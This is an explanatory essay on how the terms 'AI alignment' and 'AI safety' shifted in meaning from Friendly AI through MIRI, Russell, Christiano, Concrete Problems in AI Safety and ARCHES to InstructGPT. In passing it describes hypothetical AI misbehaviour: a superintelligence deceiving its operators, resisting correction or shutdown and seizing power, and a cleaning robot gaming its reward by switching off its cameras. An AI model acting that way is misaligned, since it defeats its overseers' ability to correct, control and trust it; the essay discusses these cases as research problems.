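# How the meanings of "AI alignment" and "AI safety" changed as the terms spread

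## The two terms, the people who used them and the fear of dilution

Two people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) can now understand the sentence "This model is well aligned" in different ways. An engineer at a company that sells a chatbot will probably take it to mean that the model, the trained program behind the chatbot, follows instructions, stays polite and seldom makes things up. The engineer has tests for most of this. A researcher who worries about human extinction will take the sentence as a claim about what the system is ultimately trying to bring about, and about whether it would stay harmless if it became more capable than the people supervising it. The researcher may doubt that anyone has a good test for that yet.

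"AI alignment" and "AI safety" name two overlapping fields of research. In the 2010s a small community adopted both terms for its work on existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. The terms have since spread to companies, universities, parliaments and newspapers. "Alignment" is now also an everyday word for making chatbots obedient and inoffensive, and "AI safety" can include discrimination, misinformation and harm to children. Some members of the original community regard this as a loss. Their critics reply that the terms never had a fixed meaning, or that other people used the word "safety" first.

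### Who uses the words

The existential-risk community grew up around a few institutes and internet forums. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces it from 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the worry to a wide audience. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The community draws heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Much of its thinking developed outside universities, as Transformer's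 *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. A group like this can probably keep a technical vocabulary steady for years, because most of the people using the words have read the same essays, unlike outsiders who pick up the words.

Machine-learning engineers use "alignment" in a more immediate sense. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) calls this sense "task reliability": an AI is aligned if it does what its makers or users want it to do. A team can align a language model to follow instructions, for example, or a vision model to describe pictures accurately. The best-known case is the paper in which OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper observed that language models produced untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and concluded that "these models are not aligned with their users". To address this, OpenAI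 used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. This use of "alignment" is reasonable, because a company with a product needs a word for the gap between what the model does and what its makers intended.

AI ethics is the research field that studies how AI systems harm people and groups, focusing on fairness and accountability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, contrast its long engagement with injustice and tangible harms with AI safety's efforts to prevent risks from what AI systems may be able to do. When AI ethics researchers speak of alignment, they tend to mean agreement with some social standard. Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that passes the engineers' test because it maximises clicks, as its designers wished, but fails the ethicists'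 test because it feeds addiction or polarisation. Some ethicists distrust the word altogether. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, object that "alignment" suggests moral harmony to the public, while technical work usually measures it by narrow proxies, such as a model of people's preferences.

The word "safety" has a different history among staff in "trust and safety" departments. The *About Us* page of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) defines them as the people who develop and enforce the rules on acceptable behaviour and content online. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* dates the emergence of the term "trust and safety" to 1999 to 2010 and names the auction site eBay as an early adopter. At eBay, "safety" meant keeping the platform's users safe. The first teams dealt with fraud, spam and trolling. With social media, the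 job grew to include large-scale content moderation, which means deciding which speech a platform will carry and removing the rest. TSPA acknowledges that companies also had a commercial reason, since unchecked abuse would erode their reputations and profits. To people with this background, a chatbot that insults a customer is a familiar sort of problem, one they already call a "safety" problem.

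Governments adopted the terms late and have mostly preferred the broadest usage. The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, in the United Kingdom, commissioned a series of scientific reports. For the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) worked with an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that reports of this kind often treat "safety" as managing every sort of risk from advanced AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists both the assessment of "downstream" impacts and the assessment of loss of control under the heading of risk assessment.

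### Four kinds of semantic drift

Semantic drift is change in what people use a word to mean. Linguists have been classifying its forms since the nineteenth century, and *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) collects standard examples. In widening, a word comes to cover more, as when Middle English *dogge*, which named a dog of a specific breed, became "dog", which covers all breeds. In narrowing, a word comes to cover less, as when *mete*, Old English for any food, became "meat". In transfer, a word moves to a different object, often a neighbouring one, as when a word for the jaw became "cheek". A word can also become more negative, as "silly" did when it went from describing someone helpless who deserved sympathy to describing someone who lacks common sense.

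A word can go through several of these changes, and different groups can be at different stages at the same time. It is therefore risky to say that "safety" has widened or that "alignment" has moved without specifying whose usage has changed.

Psychologists use "concept creep" for the widening of words for harm, such as "trauma" and "bullying". Baes and colleagues distinguish horizontal creep, in which a word spreads to new kinds of harm, from vertical creep, in which it spreads to milder ones. "AI safety" would creep horizontally if it grew from rogue AI to include AI-assisted bioterrorism, where the stakes are still enormous, and vertically if it grew to include a chatbot's tasteless joke. People who complain of dilution mostly seem to mean the vertical kind.

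### The fear of dilution

Message dilution is the loss of a message's original content as more people repeat it. In the 2010s effective altruists worried about this for their movement's ideas in general, not only those about AI. The standard statement of the worry is *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), by Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement. Vaughan starts from the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a sentence down a line and it comes out garbled. In Vaughan's model, a channel garbles ideas less, and so has higher fidelity, if it leaves room for many ideas and for detail, reaches people in a setting where they might change their minds, and lets the speaker correct misunderstandings. Long private conversations do well on all these counts, while political quarrels on Twitter do badly on all of them.

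Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A philosophy paper had set out the argument with its qualifications, but newspapers turned it into advice to join Wall Street and save the world. The practical lesson was to rely less on mass media and more on personal contact and detailed writing, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* repeats it. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a later reply by an experienced social-media campaigner, calls the model widely referenced within the movement.

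One passage in Vaughan's essay closely resembles the later dispute over AI terms. Effective altruists call a cause "high impact" when there is strong evidence for it and it is large, neglected and solvable. Vaughan imagined a future in which people kept the phrase but lowered the standard, applying it to any cause with some evidence and a plausible plan. Vaughan was unsure whether this was a serious danger, but people who invoke the fear tend to state it with more confidence.

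Two years later Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, put numbers on the same idea in *You Get About Five Words*. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day exchange about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people can share perhaps 200,000 words, or a few books. A hundred people can have several blog posts in common, and a thousand people can have one. Anyone who wants to coordinate thousands has about five words. Raemon warned at the top of the post that the numbers were made up. A reader of *You have about Five Words*, the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought they were too pessimistic and guessed that at least a thousand effective altruists had a book's worth of reading in common. The objection is fair, and it suggests that the amount of shared reading matters as much as audience size.

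Both essays have implications for names, though neither is about choosing them. If a large audience takes in only a few words, the label may be most of what they hear, and they will fill in the rest from the words' ordinary meanings. "Alignment" and "safety" are common English words with mild associations, and neither suggests extinction. A commenter under *You Get About Five Words* raised the practical problem of how to build ideas that are much longer than five words but have five-word versions that can stand in for them when necessary. LessWrong writers also used the term "idea inoculation" for the danger that someone who has met a poor version of an idea may decide they already know it and not listen when they meet a better one.

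### Four predictions

Vaughan and Raemon did not say what would prove them wrong, but applying their account to "alignment" and "AI safety" yields four predictions that later evidence can test.

1. Specialists stop understanding one another. David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, reports an early sign in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. A researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, Krueger remarks, the same person might have said the opposite. The prediction fails if specialists can usually tell from context which sense a colleague means.

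2. Research effort goes to the weaker meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, explain why a label could have this effect: the boundaries of a field influence what its members read, whom they work with and who counts as an expert. If polite chatbots count as alignment, a funder can pay for politeness and believe that it has paid for protection against a takeover.

3. The public hears only the weaker message. People would then associate "AI safety" with offensive or inaccurate chatbots and would not know that some researchers fear extinction.

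4. Law and policy address only the weaker concern. Jha and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which mentions "alignment with human intent" but does not separate the different things that people call alignment. They warn that an auditor could end up testing for demographic bias when the real concern was an AI that copies itself without permission, or the reverse.

The word "only" makes the last two predictions easy to refute. One newspaper story about extinction, or one clause about loss of control, would be enough. A fairer test would measure proportions, but even then, research on preventing an AI takeover could grow tenfold while becoming a smaller share of everything called "alignment".

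Cause is harder to establish. Companies would have paid engineers to make chatbots polite whatever anyone called the work. The different meanings may also be a result of the communities being separate, rather than the cause. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, and that the two sides disagree about what alignment means. Researchers who seldom write papers together have few chances to notice that they use a word differently.

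### The rival hypothesis

A term's meaning may instead widen because the term has become popular. In 2006 the programmer Martin Fowler described "semantic diffusion", in which a well-defined word spreads through a wider community and its definition weakens. Willison (2025), in *Semantic Diffusion*, quotes Fowler and laments that this happened to "vibe coding". The term was meant for code that a person produces with a language model and never reviews, but people were soon using it for any code written with a model's help. On Fowler's account, popular terms are the most susceptible because more people pass them on, so a term may have kept its exact meaning only because few people took it up. *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), a later post by another programmer, recalls that Fowler was fairly cheerful about the outcome, since "object-oriented" and "patterns" had blurred in the same way and then recovered.

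On this view, "alignment" and "AI safety" widened because they had succeeded, and their first meaning survives beside the new ones. The history of English does not show whether such survival is likely. "Cheek" no longer means the jaw and "silly" no longer expresses sympathy, but "mouse" has named a computer device for decades and still names the rodent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests that the gravity of the most extreme risks helped make "AI safety" prominent and broad in international reports.

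If the rival hypothesis is right, specialists should cope by adding qualifiers, as some already do with "AI existential safety". Work on the original problem should grow in absolute terms, and public attention and the law should cover extreme risks as well as harms from systems already in use.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that the wide meaning is better. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, even though those researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. If that is right, widening the term would bring the field's practice into line with a definition that many of its researchers already accept. However, Baes and colleagues report that researchers who study concept creep blame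 the widening of harm-related words for trivialising harm, as well as crediting it with helping people recognise and redress serious harms.

The original meaning of "alignment" may also never have been precise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that even the modest idea of matching a person's intentions is ambiguous, because an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. People can therefore disagree about what counts as alignment without anyone having changed the word's definition.

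LaCroix and colleagues point out a difficulty for the rival hypothesis: an audience can come away with the wrong meaning of a word even when all its meanings survive. It is normal for a word to have several related senses, and they call the ordinary kind "innocent polysemy". In the "strategic" kind, a speaker gains from the ambiguity. For example, a company can let the public hear a moral assurance in "aligned" and fall back on a narrow technical definition when challenged. Incentives can sustain this ambiguity without any plan to deceive.

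## 2000 to 2020: how the names were chosen and defined

### "Friendly AI" and the "control problem"

The existential-risk community tried several names before it settled on "alignment". The first was "Friendly AI". When Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, he hoped to build an advanced AI and believed that people could control one as long as it was Friendly. Burden and colleagues summarise a Friendly AI as one that is generally benevolent and whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. The name's weakness, which later names shared, was that its intended meaning differed from its ordinary one. "Friendly" usually describes how someone behaves in company, but Yudkowsky used it for what a machine would do with almost unlimited power over the physical world.

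Yudkowsky also proposed which values such a machine should act on. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever their wishes then agreed. Friendly AI therefore included both working out what is good for people and getting a machine to pursue it. Later writers disagreed about whether "alignment" includes both.

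*Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of close ties with transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. It dates the field's separation from transhumanism and move into the mainstream from 2013. Around then, the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University.

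In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote of "the control problem". Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party relies on another whose interests may differ, as shareholders rely on a manager. Bostrom pointed out that a project to build a superintelligence has two such problems, because the sponsors have to trust the developers and the developers have to trust the machine. The control problem is the second of these. The developers can limit what the machine is able to do, for example by sealing it in a "box" with no connection to the outside world, or they can shape its goals. "Control" covers both approaches, while "alignment" later came to mean only shaping the machine's goals.

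### Russell's "value alignment" and MIRI's "aligned"

The word "alignment" seems to have reached the community through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In November 2014, in an online debate about whether the danger from AI was a myth, Russell wrote that the field would need to solve "the value alignment problem". He was worried that a machine's utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, might leave out something people care about a great deal. A machine that optimises only a few quantities will often push all the others to extremes.

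Russell gave a fuller account in an essay for Edge, a website where scientists debate large questions. He argued that improving a machine's ability to make decisions does not ensure that it makes better ones. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips may invent wonderful technologies while it converts everything within reach into paper clips. AI researchers had adopted from economics and operations research the habit of taking the utility function as given, and they treated a bad one as somebody else's responsibility. Russell wanted the machine to learn what people value by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, and would learn to help its owner get it without wanting coffee itself.

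From the start, Russell applied the term to less capable systems as well as to superintelligence, so people who later used "alignment" for ordinary products could have cited him. In the essay, he mentions "species-ending problems" but also gives a "much more immediate reason" to study value alignment, which is that domestic robots and self-driving cars will have to share many human values. He makes the same point about "subintelligent systems" in slides that the Future of Life Institute published.

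It is less clear who coined the phrase. Yudkowsky credited Russell with "value alignment problem", but when asked at a public event, Russell said he had not named the problem. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper that hardly anyone cited. Russell may have known the paper or arrived at the words independently.

A MIRI staff member later recalled that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished document on 23 December. MIRI left out the word "value" because readers might think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem, or that people and machines each have values and need to compromise.

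The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), contains MIRI's first formal definition of "aligned". Soares and Fallenstein reserved the term for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. They observed that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent machine would therefore have a reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist attempts to change it, even if nobody had given it a hostile goal. They named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. The research they proposed was mostly mathematical, and included the problems of how an agent should reason about an action it will not take and how it should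 model a world that contains the agent itself.

One early reader, commenting on a forum that had reposted Russell's remarks, proposed the name "AI goal alignment problem" to help MIRI gain support in industry, calling this "just a branding suggestion". The reader argued that a company with a stock-trading program that rewrote its own code would pay for a proof that the program's goal was still to make a profit. An institute that worked on preserving a machine's goals would sound more useful to such a company than one concerned with the friendliness of AI.

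### How "AI alignment" became the standard name

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, at first called his subject "AI control". In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, Christiano (2016) arranged the three terms from general to specific. Safety covered the problems included in the other two terms, along with others. Control meant keeping an AI system from pursuing the wrong thing. Value alignment meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences, including finding out what those preferences are.

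He changed his terms in 2017, after an email discussion with several people at MIRI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" and proposed "AI alignment" for the problem between developers and their machine that Bostrom had described. Yudkowsky (2015) criticizes the alternatives in *AI alignment*, a page on the reference site Arbital. "Control" sounded adversarial, as though a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and someone had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" made the work sound like an optional extra. Yudkowsky observed that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what a bridge is for. "Alignment" was meant to suggest pointing a rocket in a particular direction as a normal part of building it.

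In 2016 Christiano counted the study of human preferences as part of alignment. By April 2018 he had given "alignment" a meaning close to his old "control". An AI was now aligned with an operator if it was trying to do what the operator wanted, and working out what people ought to want was a separate problem. A careful writer's use of the word had therefore changed within about seventeen months, long before any company could have diluted it.

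The name then spread through a few publications and websites. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, took its name that July. In April 2020 Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment". Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* introduced the term to general readers in October 2020. Christian devoted much of the book to unfair predictions and biased data, so many people who first read about "alignment" there learned it as a term that included those problems.

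Russell, who had probably given the community the word "alignment", moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and gave his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. By 2020 he preferred "control", the term the community had dropped.

### Four definitions and three cases

Three hypothetical cases help in comparing the early definitions: a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk and hits her, a hiring tool ranks women lower because it has learned from a firm's past decisions, and an advanced AI seizes power against its operators' wishes. The table gives the key words of each definition and what they imply for these cases. The implications are this report's inferences, not the original writers'.

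| Definition of alignment | Car hits a pedestrian | Hiring tool ranks women lower | Advanced AI seizes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in Edge: a utility function "well aligned with human values" | Not a failure of alignment if the car gave her life its proper weight | A failure, if fair treatment is among human values | A failure |
| Soares and Fallenstein: "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals" | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | A failure |
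| Yudkowsky: advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world" | Outside it, unless the AI is advanced enough; then a failure | Outside it, unless the AI is advanced enough; then a failure | A failure |
| Christiano in 2018: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do" | Not a failure, because the car made an honest mistake | Depends on what the employer wants and what the tool is trying to do | A failure |

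The seizure of power is the only case that has the same answer in every row, which is probably why the differences did little harm while everyone who used the word was thinking about that sort of case.

Under Russell's test, whether the car's crash is a failure of alignment depends on the cause. If its cameras missed the pedestrian, the crash is not a failure of alignment, because nothing was wrong with what the car valued. It is one if the designers rewarded the car so heavily for punctuality that it took risks with people's lives. Christiano made a similar distinction in terms of motive. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help but can still misunderstand an instruction. On his definition, an assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the employer prefers them to oranges is aligned, and teaching the assistant about fruit would make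 it more useful but no more aligned.

The hiring tool raises the question of whose wishes count. If an employer wants to discriminate and the tool does so, it is aligned in Christiano's sense. Russell's phrase "human values" does not clearly rule this out, because people disagree about what fairness requires, and Russell himself conceded that values show "regional variations". Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports a later exchange in which he denied that anyone he knew in the field expected to put one universal set of values into a machine. It is also unclear what a hiring tool is "trying" to do. Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise" here, and he warned against assuming that a system intends whatever its designers trained it to optimise. He pointed out that evolution optimised human beings for reproduction, but that it would be wrong to say people want nothing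 else.

The definitions diverge again if the third case is changed slightly, so that a dictator orders an AI to seize power and it obeys. The AI is aligned with its operator in Christiano's sense, but no one would call the result beneficial or good in the sense of MIRI's definition or Yudkowsky's. Under Christiano's definition, an AI could also, in principle, cause a catastrophe through a sincere misunderstanding while remaining aligned. Shah still defended this narrower definition because it separates a machine's motivation from its competence. He thought a machine with good motives was much less likely to cause human extinction, though it might still do so by, for example, building a successor with bad ones.

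Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected to Christiano's definition. He worried that an AI with good intentions could still corrupt people's values, by giving them power or temptations they were unprepared for, or by producing moral arguments that were persuasive but wrong. Christiano's definition excluded such problems from "alignment", and Dai feared that people would therefore think them less important. He also argued that MIRI had used the word in a broader sense first. Christiano replied that nearly all the work people called alignment fitted his narrower sense, which he later called "intent alignment" to avoid confusion. He thought Yudkowsky's definition was far too broad, because almost everyone who works on AI, including people who only make it more capable, believes their work will help produce good outcomes.

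The dates do not show which meaning came first. Yudkowsky created the Arbital page in March 2015 and updated it in January 2017, so its broad definition predates Christiano's from 2018, and the copy that Yudkowsky and others maintain on LessWrong still has it. But the MIRI agenda is older and narrower. Soares (2017), by then MIRI's executive director, introduced a talk at Google that April as being about aligning smarter-than-human AI with "operators' goals", which is close to Christiano's meaning. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes a comment in which Bensinger acknowledged that "AI alignment" clashes with both Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment". In 2022 and 2023, people argued over whether the term had an original meaning to lose.

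None of the four definitions mentions extinction. The people who wrote them thought that a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goals would probably be catastrophic, but they explained why in the surrounding text, so the definitions didn't need to include the danger. Someone who adopted one of the definitions without those arguments would learn that alignment is about what a machine values or is trying to do, and could reasonably apply the term to a harmless machine.

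### "AI safety" and its concrete problems

"AI safety" has a separate history. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining the term in a 2011 publication, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. An award announcement is weak evidence that he was the first to use the term, but it does show that the term was in use several years before it became popular. Yampolskiy's title already opposed safety engineering to machine ethics.

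In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter on AI that attracted thousands of signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the research agenda that accompanied the letter, proposed research on how to get AI's "unprecedented benefits" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". This language was milder than that of MIRI's agenda a few weeks earlier, and a researcher with no interest in superintelligence could comfortably endorse it. "Robust and beneficial AI" also served for a time as a name for the whole field, though it never displaced the shorter names.

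The paper that did most to define "AI safety" for machine-learning researchers appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Christiano was among them. They took safety to mean preventing accidents. In an accident, the designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system that results does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

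1. Avoiding negative side effects. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
2. Avoiding reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it may switch off its cameras or cover the mess with something.
3. Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
4. Safe exploration. The robot may try out different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
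5. Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems arise when the designer has specified the wrong objective. The third arises when the objective is right but impractical to check often. The fourth arises when something goes wrong while the robot is learning, and the fifth when the robot meets conditions unlike those of its training.

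The difficulty with the vase also applies to much more powerful machines. The obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that it would then try to stop other people from changing them too. Designers could instead compare what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising the robot's influence over its environment, using a standard measure of how many distinct outcomes an agent can bring about. On that measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. MIRI had already worked on problems of this kind, and the paper cites research on low-impact agents and on machines that resist being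 shut down.

Amodei and colleagues nevertheless did not base their case on superintelligence. They wrote that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios. In their view, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) made the same case on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He described earlier discussion as mostly "very hypothetical and speculative" and called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

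They also left out most of what AI ethics researchers studied. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but that they were addressing a different class of problem. Psychologists would call the result vertical creep, because "safety" now covered harms as minor as a broken vase but did not yet cover a different kind of harm, such as discrimination. However, a hiring tool that discriminates although its designers wanted fair decisions meets the paper's definition of an accident, because its results are harmful and unexpected. The paper leaves it out only by listing fairness as a separate subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the paper's problems with systems in use and concluded that existing frameworks did not adequately address those systems' failures.

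Amodei and colleagues worried little about language systems. They thought that systems that only make recommendations to people, "such as speech systems", could usually do relatively little harm, and were more concerned about machines that directly control things such as industrial processes. Within a few years, most arguments about AI safety were about systems that produce text.

### Did researchers broaden "safety" to win acceptance?

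Krueger, writing as an insider in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, recalls that the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 in what he views as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable, by including things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. If he is right, the community itself deliberately began diluting the term's meaning.

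Some of the evidence fits Krueger's later account. MIRI had only recently given up the "Singularity" name, and the field was moving away from transhumanism. The open letter and the 2016 paper both presented concerns that overlapped with Bostrom's and MIRI's in terms that mainstream researchers could accept, and the paper openly avoided extreme scenarios. There was also something to gain from using such terms. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that the idea of existential risk from AI had first become popular as science fiction, and that sensational press coverage put some academics off the subject. But because Krueger co-wrote that report, it does not independently confirm his account.

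The stated reasons were different. Amodei and colleagues and Olah said they wanted precision, and problems that people could experiment on right away. They may also have wanted respectability, but researchers could test most of the five problems on the systems of the day, which is good evidence that they meant what they said. Critch and Krueger themselves gave a similar explanation in 2020. They wrote that most work that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems "for the sake of concreteness". Amodei and colleagues' paper and Olah's post both acknowledge that machine-learning researchers already had a large literature on robustness and safe exploration, and any name that covered this literature was going to be broader than existential risk.

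Safety engineers object, more basically, that the word "safety" never belonged to the existential-risk community to broaden. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial machinery, which defines a system as safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. A car crash is a textbook example of such harm. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk and systemic injustice among the things that "safety" has expanded to include. By their standard, applying "AI safety" to self-driving cars, as in Krueger's account, brought the term closer to what engineers had always meant by safety.

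Engineers were already uneasy about this use of "safety". In November 2018, Peter Ladkin sent a message titled *AI and safety* to a safety engineers' mailing list. He commented on a description of the field as aligning systems with human values and keeping them aligned as they improved themselves. He could find no connection to harm or damage, "avoidance of which is the usual definition of safety", and wondered whether the writers were talking about reliability instead.

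Fearnley and Habli's argument seems stronger for injustice than for extinction. Killing everyone is plainly a harm to human health, and a safety engineer who accepted that an AI system might do it would hardly consider it outside the field. The harm is new only in its scale and in how speculative it is. Still, Fearnley and Habli's history shows that "broadened" depends on the starting point. Adding car crashes widened "AI safety" for someone who had learned it as a name for preventing extinction, while for an engineer who had worked on braking systems, extinction was the addition.

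Krueger's account of what happened is therefore better supported than the explanation of why. The 2016 paper applied the word "safety" to problems much milder than extinction, and people concerned about extinction helped to write it. But no document from the time gives winning acceptance as the reason. Krueger, who has spent years promoting a replacement term, was recalling events from about a decade earlier. The account is plausible, and the people involved could easily have had several motives at once.

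### AI existential safety

Critch and Krueger's June 2020 report, usually called ARCHES, changed the scope again. Its subject was "existential safety", and it focused on human extinction. Critch and Krueger chose extinction over catastrophes in general because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. This may slightly understate MIRI's agenda, which warned of "catastrophic damage" but moved on to mathematics within a page or two.

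Critch and Krueger explained how existential safety relates to the safety and ethics of existing systems, and summed up the relationship in a diagram. They made three points:

1. The AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose an existential risk.
2. Those systems did raise safety problems, and some solutions might carry over to more powerful ones. A method that makes self-driving cars safer could help later if it generalises. If it works on cars and then fails on more capable systems, it could create a false sense of security.
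3. Those systems also raised ethical problems, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. People did not usually count these as safety problems, because they seldom threaten anyone's physical safety directly. They could become matters of existential safety if AI grew powerful enough, much as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public.

Critch and Krueger treated safety and ethics as different subjects, and held that parts of each bear on existential safety. They saw the overlap as an advantage because it gave researchers with different concerns a reason to work together, and they did not say that either subject was unimportant.

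Critch and Krueger also separated existential safety from alignment. The usual picture of alignment has one person, or one group acting as one, giving instructions to one AI system. Of the 29 research directions in ARCHES, only 12 fit that picture, and the other 17 involve several people, several AI systems or both. If two companies each have an AI that does what its owner wants, the competition between them could still end badly for everyone else. Critch and Krueger called an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the world in a way that humanity could not stop. They argued that a system might do this without being as generally intelligent as a person, so the danger did not have to come from a superintelligence.

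The term "AI existential safety" caught on among specialists, though its meaning varied somewhat. In 2023, Burden and colleagues defined it as preventing risks morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. This is broader than the focus on extinction in ARCHES because it includes futures in which people survive but lose everything that makes survival worthwhile. Meanwhile, "AI alignment" was replacing "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" was now the more popular and more specific term. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that Yarin Gal, who directed research alongside him at the British government's AI safety institute, identified with "AI safety" but not with "AI existential safety".

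## 2020 to 2023: alignment becomes the word for training chatbots

### GPT-3 had the ability but did not follow instructions

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. It could translate, summarise and answer questions about code, though it is weak by today's standards. Getting it to do these things on request was difficult because OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of text from the internet. It treated whatever a person typed as the beginning of a document and continued from there.

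In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. As a prediction this was quite reasonable, because a web page that begins with one writing exercise may well go on to others. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 answered the question about the program about half the time.

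People who used GPT-3 learned to write their requests as unfinished documents. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the sequel to his post on the two terms, Krueger gives the example of a user who types "Strawberry -> Fraise", "Orange -> Orange" and then "Apple ->". GPT-3 would probably continue with "Pomme". The model could already translate, but the user had to write a text that a translation would naturally complete. Krueger recalls that technical problems most researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight, because everyone could now see a gap between what a model could do and what it did.

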